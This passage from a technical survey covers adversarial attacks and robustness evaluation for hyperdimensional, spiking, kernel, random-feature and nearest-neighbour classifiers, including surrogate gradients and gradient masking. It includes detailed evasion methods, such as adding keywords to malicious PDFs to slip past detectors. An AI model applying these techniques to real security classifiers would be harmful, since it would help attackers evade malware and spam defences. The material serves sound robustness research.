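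The experiment used 200 correctly classified MNIST images of each digit, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. When the classifier resolved tied votes by a fixed rule, the attack fooled it on 78% of the images. Successful attacks took a median of fewer than 5,000 queries.

This attack has a query limit but no fixed ε, so the result does not mean that the classifier has 22% robust accuracy at a particular budget. Successful attacks typically changed about 100 pixels, with a perturbation of Euclidean norm 2 to 4 and a largest single-pixel change of 0.3 to 0.8. Some of these largest changes exceed 0.5, and an attacker allowed to change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image plain grey.

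When their classifier breaks ties at random, it can give the same image different labels on different runs. By the estimate above, about 3% of the coordinates are tied, so about 285 entries of each hypervector are random. Yang and Ren classified each test image 1,000 times. About 70% of the images were classified correctly every time, about 15% were almost always misclassified, and the rest varied. An attacker has to average the loss of such a model over several runs, and an evaluator has to decide how often an image must be misclassified for the attack to count as successful.

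A surrogate derivative would have answered their objection for an attacker who knows the model. The Hamming distance to a class hypervector C is (1 − h·C/D)/2, which is smooth in h. Multiplying by position hypervectors and adding are smooth too. Only the table and the vote need surrogates, and the attacker can use a long chord for the table and a bell curve for the vote. The gradient for pixel j is a sum over 10,000 coordinates, where each term is the product of the loss gradient, the slope of the vote, the position entry and the chord. Computing it for all 784 pixels takes about as much arithmetic as encoding the image.

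Their attacker cannot do this, because the hypervectors are secret. But finite differences and SPSA need only the distances, which the attacker sees. Moving a pixel across its whole range flips about 140 coordinates, which measurably changes the distances because they come in units of 1/10,000. Non-differentiability rules out only infinitely small steps. A one-sided gradient with large steps would take 785 queries, so their median attack used as many queries as six such gradients. They compared their algorithm only with simpler versions of itself, so we don't know whether a gradient attack would have beaten 78%, or matched it with smaller changes.

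They also tested two defences by reusing the 2,000 adversarial images they had generated. About half still fooled a classifier retrained with those images, and fewer than 10% fooled a classifier with fresh random hypervectors. Neither figure measures robustness to a new attack, in which an attacker with access to the new classifier would run the algorithm or use a surrogate gradient against it.

### How far the choice changes the result

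The best measurements of how a surrogate affects measured robustness come from spiking neural networks. Their neurons add up incoming signals over several time steps and emit a 1 when the total passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. This threshold is the same kind of step as a sign activation, repeated through many layers. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) identified severe gradient vanishing at this step as an obstacle, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that the attack from that paper had a gradient of zero everywhere for some inputs.

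Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, attacked one network with 19 different surrogates. The network, the attack (FGSM), the images (CIFAR-10) and the budget (8/255 in the infinity norm) stayed the same. These are some of the results, with widths measured in units of the neuron's potential:

| Surrogate slope | Accuracy after the attack |
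|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% |
| Straight-through | 85.8% |
| Rectangle, width 0.25 | 85.5% |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 46.5% |
| Rectangle, width 4 | 78.7% |
| Triangle, half-width 0.25 | 81.3% |
| Triangle, half-width 1 (used in training) | 38.8% |
| Triangle, half-width 3 | 67.6% |
| Best exponential | 34.3% |
| Broken by any of the 19 | 27.8% |

An evaluator who used only the straight-through estimator would have concluded that the attack barely worked. For both the rectangle and the triangle, accuracy under attack is highest when the surrogate is very narrow or very wide, as expected from the trade-off between approximation accuracy and vanishing gradients. The accuracy in the last row is more than six points below that of the best single surrogate, so different surrogates break different images.

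Height also made a difference, as two exponentials with the same width but different heights left 34.3% and 37.0%. Height would cancel out of an FGSM step for an encoder with a single sign layer. But in a spiking network, a neuron that fires also resets its own potential, so some routes from input to loss pass through more step functions than others, and height changes the relative weight of those routes.

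*Attacking the Spike* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with seven surrogates on several networks. The choice of surrogate greatly affected the attack, although earlier work had found that it matters little in training. The worst surrogate also varied between experiments. A surrogate that trains a network well is therefore not necessarily a good one for attacking it.

Wang and colleagues set the width for each neuron separately, in proportion to its average distance from the threshold during the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, attacks using the training surrogate succeeded 75% of the time. Searching for the best single width for an arctangent surrogate raised this to 84%, which was most of the gain, and adapting the width for each neuron and input raised it to 88%. For another type of neuron, attacks using a gradient rule derived from a different neuron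 model succeeded 43% of the time, while attacks using the adaptive surrogate succeeded 99% of the time.

Their comparison also shows that the ranking of surrogates can depend on how long the attack runs. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reported that its method, which differentiates the neurons' average firing rates, beat the ordinary surrogate attack. Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations on the same CIFAR-10 network and found the reverse, 64% against 75%. They suggest that earlier comparisons, which used ten iterations, favored methods whose loss rises quickly at first.

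This makes some reported defences hard to interpret. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains a network so that fewer neurons have potentials in the region where the surrogate's slope is nonzero. Moving potentials away from the threshold could make the network more robust, because the real steps would be harder to flip. It would also shrink the gradient of any attack that uses the same surrogate, even if the network were no harder to fool. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds surprising resilience in some undefended spiking networks and links it to sparse input gradients. But those gradients pass through a surrogate, so their sparsity partly reflects which surrogate the evaluator chose. In both cases, an attack with wider surrogates would help to distinguish real robustness from an effect of the surrogate.

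A sign-based hyperdimensional encoder has one layer of steps instead of dozens, so there is less room for errors to build up and the spread between surrogates may be smaller. The evaluator can measure this spread with little compute by running PGD with perhaps five surrogate widths, from a tenth of the typical shift in z to ten times that shift, and counting an image as broken if any run changes the real classifier's prediction.

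## Kernel machines and random-feature classifiers

Kernel machines need no surrogate derivatives because their scores are smooth functions of the input, apart from a few kinks. A gradient attack can still fail where the scores are almost flat, and then it is hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is stuck.

### The gradient of a kernel score

A kernel machine's score for one class is

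f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

In a binary support vector machine, αᵢ is positive for training examples of one class and negative for those of the other. The weights, the examples and the offset b are constants during an attack, so the gradient is the same weighted sum with each kernel replaced by its gradient:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓK(x, xᵢ)

The chain rule gives the kernel gradients. The derivative of x·xᵢ is xᵢ, and that of the squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² is 2(x − xᵢ). Two kernels are called "Laplacian". One uses the Euclidean distance, whose derivative is a vector of length 1 pointing away from xᵢ. The other uses ‖x − xᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, whose derivative in each coordinate is the sign of the difference.

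| Kernel | K(x, xᵢ) | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ | p·(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹·xᵢ |
| Gaussian | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ·K·(x − xᵢ) |
| Laplacian, Euclidean distance | exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₂/σ) | −(K/σ)·(x − xᵢ)/‖x − xᵢ‖₂ |
| Laplacian, absolute distance | exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h) | −(K/h)·sign(x − xᵢ) |

A polynomial kernel's gradient does not fade with distance. A Gaussian kernel's gradient is zero at xᵢ, grows with distance at first and then fades quickly. Both Laplacian kernels are steepest right next to xᵢ, and their gradients fade more slowly than the Gaussian's.

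For the Gaussian kernel the whole sum can be regrouped as

∇f(x) = 2γ·[ Σᵢ αᵢKᵢxᵢ − (Σᵢ αᵢKᵢ)·x ]

where Kᵢ is short for K(x, xᵢ). With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, this takes about 47 million multiplications for the distances and as many again for the sum. Support vector machines are cheaper to attack. As Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain, only training examples on or inside the margin get a nonzero weight, and the rest drop out of the sum.

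Biggio and colleagues use the absolute-distance kernel in the attack described below, but their printed gradient has (x − xᵢ) where the correct one has sign(x − xᵢ). This error can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose three harmless files lie at the same total distance from x, so that their kernel values are equal. A keyword occurs 5 times in x, 4 times in two of the files and 10 times in the third. Up to a positive factor, the correct slope for that keyword is −(1 + 1 − 1) = −1, so lowering the count makes x more like the files. The printed expression gives −(1 + 1 − 5) = 3, which raises the count. In general, the printed gradient moves each coordinate towards a weighted mean of the nearby examples instead of a weighted median.

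The absolute distance has a kink wherever a coordinate of x equals the same coordinate of xᵢ. Any slope from −1 to 1 is a valid subgradient there, and software normally uses 0. Equal coordinates are very common with keyword counts, since most files lack most keywords.

### Descent with a density term

Biggio and colleagues consider a detector whose score g(x) is positive for malicious inputs and negative for benign ones. Their attacker doesn't stop just past the boundary, because the detector's owner could catch such inputs by moving the threshold slightly. Instead the attacker makes g as low as the budget allows, while minimising

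F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n)·Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign examples and estimates how densely they surround x. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the density estimate.

The attack includes a density term because training puts few constraints on g where there is no data. Plain gradient descent on g can drift into such a region and stop on a flat stretch where g is still positive. This is more of a danger when the decision boundary encloses the benign class, because the attacker has to find the enclosed region, and the density term points towards it. If the boundary encloses the malicious class, the attacker can leave in any direction. In a Gaussian kernel machine, the sign of the offset b determines which class is enclosed. Far from all the training examples, every kernel value is near zero, so the score is close to b, and the model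 encloses the class with the opposite sign.

The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of F and scale it to length 1.
2. Move x a fixed distance against it.
3. If x is now further from the original than the budget allows, project it back to the edge.
4. Stop when F has almost ceased to fall.

This is projected gradient descent with an extra term in the objective. The printed stopping test subtracts in the wrong order. It ends the loop when the new F minus the old F is below a small positive constant, which is already true after the first successful step. The intended difference is presumably the old F minus the new F.

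The density gradient contains a factor of 1/(nh), so λ has to be large enough for λ/(nh) to be comparable with the range of g. When plain descent already works, the density term slows it down. This happened in an attack that altered a 3 to be classified as a 7 by a linear support vector machine trained on 100 digits. With λ = 0, g fell quickly and the altered image was misclassified without looking much like a 7. With λ = 10, g fell more slowly and the image became a visible mixture of the two digits.

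The attack needs one change for discrete features such as keyword counts, which must be whole numbers. Biggio and colleagues choose the valid neighbour whose change agrees best with the direction of descent, then check that F decreases. This avoids the many queries needed to evaluate F at every valid point nearby. If the attacker can only add keywords one at a time, the method adds the keyword with the most negative derivative.

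### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, split evenly into training and test sets in five different ways. The features were the counts, each capped at 100, of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only increase these counts, by up to 50 in total, because adding an embedded object to a PDF is easy but deleting one tends to corrupt the file. The experiment measured the share of malicious files that the detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 0.5% of benign files.

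The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords to each. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding one keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next. Gaussian support vector machines took somewhat more keywords to evade. Attackers who did not know the model did only slightly worse. They labelled 100 files by querying the real detector, trained a copy on those files, and attacked the copy.

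Small neural networks seemed much more secure than either kind of support vector machine under plain gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the networks' gradients were close to zero for most malicious files, so the attack stopped after a few iterations. With the density term (λ = 500), the attack had a direction to follow from the start, and the networks missed many more files. A designer who had run only plain descent would therefore have overestimated the networks' security and chosen them on that basis. The Gaussian machine with γ = 1 also became much easier to evade with the density term. The term made the attack on the linear machine less effective, because plain descent had never stalled there.

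### How a narrow kernel goes flat

As γ grows, a Gaussian kernel becomes narrower and its gradient shrinks. The smallest positive number in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and anything below half of that, 2⁻¹⁵⁰, rounds to zero. The kernel therefore becomes exactly zero once γ‖x − xᵢ‖² exceeds 150·ln 2, or about 104 (about 87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers). In double precision the limit is about 745.

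At γ = 0.5, the Gaussian kernel rounds to zero in single precision beyond a distance of 14.4. Two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart, so most kernel values stay nonzero, at around 10⁻²². At γ = 10 the limit falls to 3.2, and most test digits have no training example that close. For those digits, all kernel values and gradients are zero, and a sign-based attack returns the image unchanged. The Laplacian kernel is much less prone to underflow because its exponent grows with the distance rather than its square. With σ = 1 it reaches zero only at a distance of about 104, and no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart.

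A large γ also affects the gradient's direction, and normalising the gradient does not fix this. Suppose the nearest training example of the true class is at a squared distance of 30 and the nearest example of a rival class is at 50. At γ = 0.01, the rival's kernel value is 82% of the true-class example's. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.005%, so the gradient contains almost no information about where the rival is, and descent on the score just moves x away from the nearest example of its own class.

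Han and Rubinstein work out where a derivative changes sign in a case with one example from each class. With equal weights, let the example of the true class be 1 unit above x in some coordinate, at a total squared distance of 4. Let the rival be 2 units above x in the same coordinate, at a squared distance of 6. Up to a positive factor, the derivative of the score is

exp(−4γ) − 2·exp(−6γ)

This is zero at γ = ½·ln 2, about 0.35. Descent raises the coordinate when γ is smaller, moving x toward the rival, and lowers it when γ is larger, moving x away from both.

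They also plotted the effect for two support vector machines trained on the same two-feature data, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000. Both classified every test point correctly. From the same two starting points, gradient descent reached the boundary of the first model, but on the second it moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps. By the arithmetic above, a single-precision gradient on the second model is exactly zero at any point more than 0.1 from every support vector.

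### The sharp change with γ

Han and Rubinstein then varied γ on real data. They used pairs of digits from MNIST, pairs from USPS, and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. An attack succeeded if plain descent on the score changed the label within 30 steps. Here are their results for 3s and 4s from MNIST:

| γ | Test accuracy | 3s classified as 4 | 4s classified as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
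| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The success rate fell sharply while ordinary accuracy barely changed. The drop was even more abrupt for other pairs, such as 1s attacked towards 2, where success fell from 90% at γ = 0.1 to 36% at γ = 0.125. On USPS, where pixels run from −1 to 1 and distances are therefore larger, the drop came at smaller values of γ. On Spambase, success declined more slowly, from 62% to 10% for legitimate emails as γ rose from 0.2 to 100.

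Han and Rubinstein's limit of 30 steps is too loose to serve as a perturbation budget. Their step rule scales each step so that the pixel with the largest derivative moves by 5 to 10 grey levels, times the square root of the step number. Over 30 steps, a pixel that always had the largest derivative could move by more than 500 levels, twice the distance from black to white. They probably applied this rule to plain descent as well as to their own method. If so, the attacks failed because they went in the wrong direction, not because the steps were too short. With explicit limits of 0.3 on any pixel and 39.2 on the total change, success on 3s fell from 34.5% at γ = 0.01 to 12.5% at γ = 0.125, a much gentler decline.

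They also looked for a way to predict the drop without running an attack. They measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest one of the other class, and calculated the share of these distances below 2/√γ. For the 3s, this share fell from 62% at γ = 0.05 to 0.3% at γ = 0.125, roughly in step with the attack's effect. They concluded that well-separated support vectors make a model more secure. But 2/√γ measures how far a kernel's influence reaches, so the share may only predict when the gradient stops responding to the other class. It does not measure how far an input is from the boundary.

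### Robust, or stuck?

On the ten-class MNIST models with γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded on about 24% of inputs. The ratio attack, which descends the quotient of the top two scores, succeeded on all of them, so plain descent had missed adversarial examples that existed. These examples did not require unusually large changes to the inputs. The average total change was about 18, compared with about 20 for the same attack on linear support vector machines, which are not generally considered robust.

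Attacks that transfer between models support this. Han and Rubinstein trained five models on separate parts of MNIST and used the ratio attack on each to fool the others, with success rates between 65% and 72%. The ratio attack thus did far better without access to the target model's parameters than plain gradient descent did with full access.

The two-class results remain open, because the ratio attack does not work with only two classes. Some of the decline there may be real. An evaluator could find out by splitting the score into P, the sum of the kernel terms that favour the true class, and N, the sum of those that favour the rival. Ascending ln N − ln P follows the direction

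2γ·(m_N − m_P)

where m_N is the average of the rival's examples, weighted by their contributions to N, and m_P is the corresponding average for the true class. The attack moves x from one average towards the other, and this direction doesn't vanish however narrow the kernel is. Nor does it need to underflow. The weights depend only on differences in squared distance, so the software can subtract the smallest exponent in each sum before exponentiating. The offset b plays no part in the direction, but the original classifier, offset included, still decides whether an attack has worked.

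They describe a narrow kernel as a defence against the gradient-descent attack, but say explicitly that they are not suggesting that a larger γ brings robustness. Yadav and colleagues leave out this qualification when they summarise the finding as reduced smoothness substantially increasing robustness.

### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran the largest comparison of kernel machines and neural networks under attack. They trained kernel machines with Gaussian kernels and Laplacian kernels based on Euclidean distance, using squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (support vector machines) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). They also tested random-feature classifiers and recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that learn how much weight to give each direction of the input when measuring distances. They compared these models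 with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network called LeNet and a much larger one called WideResNet, as well as adversarially trained versions of the first two.

Most experiments used three datasets of 28×28 grayscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extension of MNIST). Fewer used SVHN (house numbers), five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and three tabular datasets.

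Each model was tested with two white-box attacks, and the lower of the two accuracies was taken as the result. The first attack was PGD with 100 steps of size ε/10. The second, run on cross-entropy, was Croce and Hein's PGD with a self-adjusting step size, one of the four attacks in their AutoAttack suite. The other three, which include a targeted attack with the DLR loss and a gradient-free attack, were not used. SPSA, also run on cross-entropy, was used to check for gradient masking.

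The table gives accuracy after PGD for some of the models.

| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, ε = 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, ε = 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.02% | 98.6% | 0.05% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 11.4% |
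| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 12.5% |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines lose accuracy much more slowly under attack than ordinary networks do, and their clean accuracy is only slightly lower. On KMNIST, they are nearly as vulnerable as LeNet at the larger attack budget.

Gaussian kernel logistic regression is the exception. On KMNIST at ε = 40/255 it kept 73.4% accuracy, against 28.0% for the adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for the adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. The figure for the Gaussian support vector machine is 16.2% in the text but 3.9% in the results table. Gaussian kernel logistic regression was less accurate than LeNet on unaltered images, with 87.0% against 90.5% on FashionMNIST and 97.5% against 98.9% on QMNIST. Yadav and colleagues say that it also trails on KMNIST.

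The comparison with LeNet is less even than it looks, because that network was trained against attacks of 16/255 and then tested at two and a half times that budget. The gap to the other kernel machines is harder to explain, since ridge regression with the same kernel and logistic regression with the Laplacian kernel both keep 12.5%. If the gap is real, training may explain it. When logistic regression starts from zero weights and stops early, all the examples of a class have similar weights, and the score compares the input with something like a class average. Such a score would probably be harder to attack than one fitted closely to every training image, and it would be consistent with the lower clean accuracy.

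The other possibility is that the attacks got stuck. Against this, SPSA did worse than PGD on the same type of model on two other image sets. At the largest budget tested, SPSA left 43% on FashionMNIST where PGD left 35%, and 82% on QMNIST where PGD left 65%. But they report no SPSA run for this model on KMNIST, and SPSA in this form is a weak test of flatness. It averaged 32 random directions for logistic regression and 16 for the other models. If all the derivatives were the same size, it would get the sign right for about 58% of the pixels with 32 directions and 56% with 16. It also shifted each pixel by at most 0.001 when estimating a slope, so on a flat stretch it measures the same flatness as the gradient.

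All three attacks also use the cross-entropy loss, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with it. The loss probably does cause a problem for ridge regression, because training pushes the true class's score towards one constant and the other scores towards a lower one. If these constants are 1 and 0, the softmax is flat, as it is with cosines, and the attack is spread over all nine wrong classes. The margin loss, with a separate run for each wrong class, would be a better test of every kernel machine in the study.

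### Length scales and learned features

Yadav and colleagues found that Laplacian kernels with shorter length scales usually kept more accuracy under strong attacks, but often lost accuracy on clean images. The pattern was less regular for Gaussian kernels. Rougher kernels also did better than smoother ones on three of the four image sets where the team tested both. Both findings could reflect real robustness, but shortening the length scale also weakens the attack, as it did for Han and Rubinstein.

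The robustness results on SVHN are the most doubtful. A Gaussian kernel machine with σ = 0.05 had 62.6% clean accuracy and 34.4% under attack at ε = 8/255. The recursive feature machine built on it had 82.5% and 21.3%, which the paper interprets as feature learning giving up some of the base kernel's robustness. In single precision, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.05 is exactly zero beyond a distance of 0.72, and changing all 3,072 values of an SVHN image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. Unless the model rescales its inputs, an attack can therefore move the image to where the gradient is zero. The SPSA checks covered only the other three image sets.

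Kernel machines' advantage over neural networks did not extend to every kind of data. On four of the five CIFAR-10 pairs, they beat the fully connected network by up to 4 points, but LeNet did about as well as they did under Euclidean attacks and better under infinity-norm attacks. The tabular experiments used an attack that alters each column according to its type and then repairs any violated constraints. The fully connected network was clearly more robust on census records (64%, against 51% for ridge regression at the smallest budget), while ridge regression was ahead on bank-marketing data. On phishing websites, ridge regression trailed the network at the two smaller budgets, and only the recursive feature machine was clearly ahead.

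They acknowledge that the attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, that the image sets are simple, and that they offer no theoretical guarantee. They think the first limit is unlikely to matter because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces that suit gradient attacks. But a smooth loss surface doesn't guarantee that these attacks will succeed. Han and Rubinstein's narrow-kernel models were smooth, yet plain gradient descent missed three quarters of the adversarial examples.

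### Random features: more helps, unless the tails are heavy

A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by computing cosines of random projections, and the attacker backpropagates through them as through a hyperdimensional encoder. The approximation is noisy when there are few features. Yadav and colleagues trained Gaussian versions with 10,000 to 60,000 features, and both clean and robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features. A model with 50,000 features had 89.7% clean accuracy on FashionMNIST. Its accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 was 42.9%, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 50.7% for the exact Gaussian support vector machine. SPSA, which doesn't use the model's gradients, left accuracy higher, at 49.2%, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

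They take this as evidence against Hassani and Javanmard's theoretical result that more features hurt robustness. But that result concerns adversarially trained random-feature regression, and the classifiers here were trained normally, so the two results may not conflict.

Laplacian random features behaved quite differently. These are the results for 50,000 features on KMNIST:

| ε | After PGD | After SPSA |
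|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

A white-box attack with access to every parameter left the model with 71% accuracy, while SPSA, which used a crude gradient estimate from 16 random directions, left it with 8%, which is worse than guessing. Without the SPSA result, this model would look almost as robust as the Gaussian logistic regression, which kept 73.4%.

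Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of the random frequencies. To approximate a Laplacian kernel, the rows of the random matrix must come from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails occasionally produce very large values. They also say that PGD can recover from uninformative gradients over several steps with Gaussian features, but is much less able to do so with Laplacian features.

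The arithmetic supports them. Dividing a row of normal numbers by the absolute value of one more normal number gives a suitable row, and its norm is very large when the divisor is close to zero. Among 50,000 such rows, the largest norm is typically about 27,000 times the median. Among 50,000 Gaussian rows with 784 entries, the largest norm is only about a tenth larger than the median.

A long row makes its cosine steeper without widening its range. Suppose that one feature adds sin t to a score and another adds 0.01·sin(1000t). The second can change the score by at most 0.02, but its slope reaches 10, while the first's never exceeds 1. The second feature therefore dominates the exact gradient despite having little effect on the score. PGD computes this gradient correctly at every step, but the direction set by the steepest features changes from one step to the next.

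SPSA avoids this masking because it compares the loss at two separate points, and this finite step averages out shorter oscillations. With a step of 0.1 in each direction, the second feature's apparent slope is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the first feature's is almost unchanged. The exact Laplacian kernel machines, which have the same kernel but no sampled frequencies, showed no masking in the same check, so the sampling must cause it.

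An evaluator with access to the matrix can compute this averaging without any queries. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ to every pixel multiplies the average of cos(w·x + b) by exp(−δ²‖w‖²/2). Multiplying each feature's slope by that factor in the backward pass gives the exact gradient of the blurred score. The factor nearly eliminates the gradient contribution of long rows and barely changes that of short ones. As with the bell-shaped surrogate for the sign function, the forward pass stays exact and δ should suit the size of the attack's steps.

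## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles

A narrow kernel can make the gradient too small to use. In nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles, the gradient is exactly zero at almost every input because their steps and lookups keep the output constant within regions. A zero gradient does not indicate how far away the next region is. For example, a tree that splits on x₁ > 0.5 has zero gradient at both x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = 0.499.

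The distance to the boundary is often easy to compute by other means. With a single neighbour (k = 1), let a be a training example of the true class and b one of another class. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, and the distance to it from an input x on a's side is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖)

This number changes smoothly with x, but the prediction does not. An attacker can recover such information by smoothing the model so that it has a usable gradient, or by searching the regions directly.

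### A softened vote

In the real vote, a training example counts as 1 if it is among the k nearest and as 0 otherwise. In other words, it counts if its distance dᵢ from x is below a radius η that lies between the kth and the next distance. The softened vote replaces this cut-off with a sigmoid:

vᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp((dᵢ − η)/T))

The temperature T sets how gradually the vote falls with distance. The gradient of one vote is

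∇ₓvᵢ = −( vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)/T ) · (x − xᵢ)/dᵢ

It points towards the training example and is longest when dᵢ = η. At a low temperature, the attack therefore concentrates on examples at the edge of the neighbourhood, which are the easiest to bring in or push out.

A model with one feature, k = 3 and five training examples shows what the temperature does. The input is x = 0, and η is 1.05, halfway between the third and fourth distances.

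| Training example | Distance | Real vote | Soft vote, T = 0.05 | Soft vote, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class, at 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Rival, at −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| True class, at −1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Rival, at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Rival, at −2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| True class minus rival | | +1 | +0.46 | −0.21 |

Moving x right by just over 0.05 changes the prediction, because the rival at 1.1 replaces the true-class example at −1.0 among the nearest neighbours, whereas moving x left changes the prediction only once x passes −0.85.

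At T = 0.05, the slope of the softened margin is −7.9, so the attacker moves right and succeeds almost immediately. At T = 1, the slope is +0.15 because the rivals at −0.5 and −2.0 now contribute to it too. The attacker moves left, where the nearest adversarial example is 17 times as far away. The softened vote also misclassifies the unaltered input at this temperature, as the relaxed sign encoder did, so the evaluator has to score the attack with the real vote. The attack also fails at very low temperatures, such as T = 0.0001, where every computed slope is zero in single precision.

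### Attacks on nearest neighbours

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) attacked two classifiers that use a vote among nearest neighbours. One applied k-nearest neighbours with k = 75 to the pixels of MNIST digits. The other was Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), Papernot and McDaniel's defence, which looks up the 75 nearest training examples in every layer of a neural network and pools their votes.

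Among the incorrect classes, their attack picks the one whose average image is closest to the input, then selects the training examples of that class nearest to the input. It moves the input towards those examples for 400 steps, using as its objective the softened vote with a temperature of 0.25 (a "steepness" of 4).

Their softened vote differs from the real one in several ways. They fixed η at the average distance from a training example to its kth neighbour, because finding the neighbours again at each step would be slow. An input in a sparse region may then have fewer than k examples within η, and one in a dense region many more, although the real classifier always counts exactly k. The chosen examples also all belong to the target class, so the objective doesn't count how many true-class examples remain closer. With k = 75, for instance, if 60 true-class examples are closer than 40 target-class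 ones, all 100 can lie within η, but only 15 of the target-class examples get a real vote. In single precision with a steepness of 4, the sigmoid also rounds to exactly 1 once an example is about 4.2 beyond η, so that example contributes no gradient. MNIST digits are often far enough apart for this to matter.

The attack with a Euclidean penalty reduced the pixel classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 9.9%. It had no fixed budget, and its successful changes had an average length of 6.6, enough to turn 43 pixels from black to white. A baseline that uses no gradient and moves the image in a straight line towards the average image of another class reduced accuracy further, to 5.9%, but with changes of length 8.6. The infinity-norm version of the gradient attack only reduced accuracy to 85.1%. Part of that resistance may be real, since the attacker has to change the majority among 75 neighbours,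 but the attack uses too many approximations to establish how much.

DkNN fared much worse. Papernot and McDaniel had tested it with an attack that makes an image's first-layer representation resemble that of an image from another class. With changes of length about 3.4, their attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%, while the attack using the softened vote reduced it to 0.6%. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9% under their attack and 17.4% under the softened-vote attack.

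Sitawarin and Wagner also describe a search for k = 1 that moves the input straight towards each rival training example until the label changes, and keeps the shortest move. They call this search optimal, but in general it is not. Suppose the true-class example is at (0, 0), the rival at (2, 0) and the input at (0, 1). The boundary is the line x₁ = 1, so the shortest change has length 1, but the straight path to the rival crosses the boundary after a distance of about 1.12. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *AdvKNN*. For k = 1, the smallest change can be found exactly by solving a quadratic program for each rival, because being closer to the rival than to a given true-class example is a linear condition on the input.

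Li and colleagues replaced the softened vote with a single fully connected layer, which they trained to reproduce each class's share of the k votes, and sent the gradient through that layer. Their nearest-neighbour classifier works on the output of a network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. The table compares this attack with one that uses the plain network's gradients. Both use the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

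| Classifier and images | Plain network's gradients | Stand-in for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, SVHN | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, FashionMNIST | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| DkNN, MNIST | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| DkNN, SVHN | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| DkNN, FashionMNIST | 16.3% | 12.9% |

Attacking the network alone causes most of the loss of accuracy, because the neighbours are found using the network's own features, which the attack changes. Adding a fitted stand-in for the vote matters more for a single FGSM step, where it lowers nearest-neighbour accuracy on MNIST from 44.5% to 15.3%. On FashionMNIST, the stand-in makes the iterative attack slightly weaker, although its clean accuracy (89.2%) is close to that of the real vote (89.9%). Any fitted stand-in carries this risk, so an evaluator should run the attack both with and without it.

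DkNN also gives each prediction a credibility score meant to detect adversarial inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a threshold that caught 71% of the adversarial images also rejected 48% of the clean ones.

### A softened tree

The same idea works for a tree. A softened split on feature xⱼ with threshold t sends the input both ways, with probability q to the side above the threshold and 1 − q to the side below:

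q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xⱼ − t)/s))

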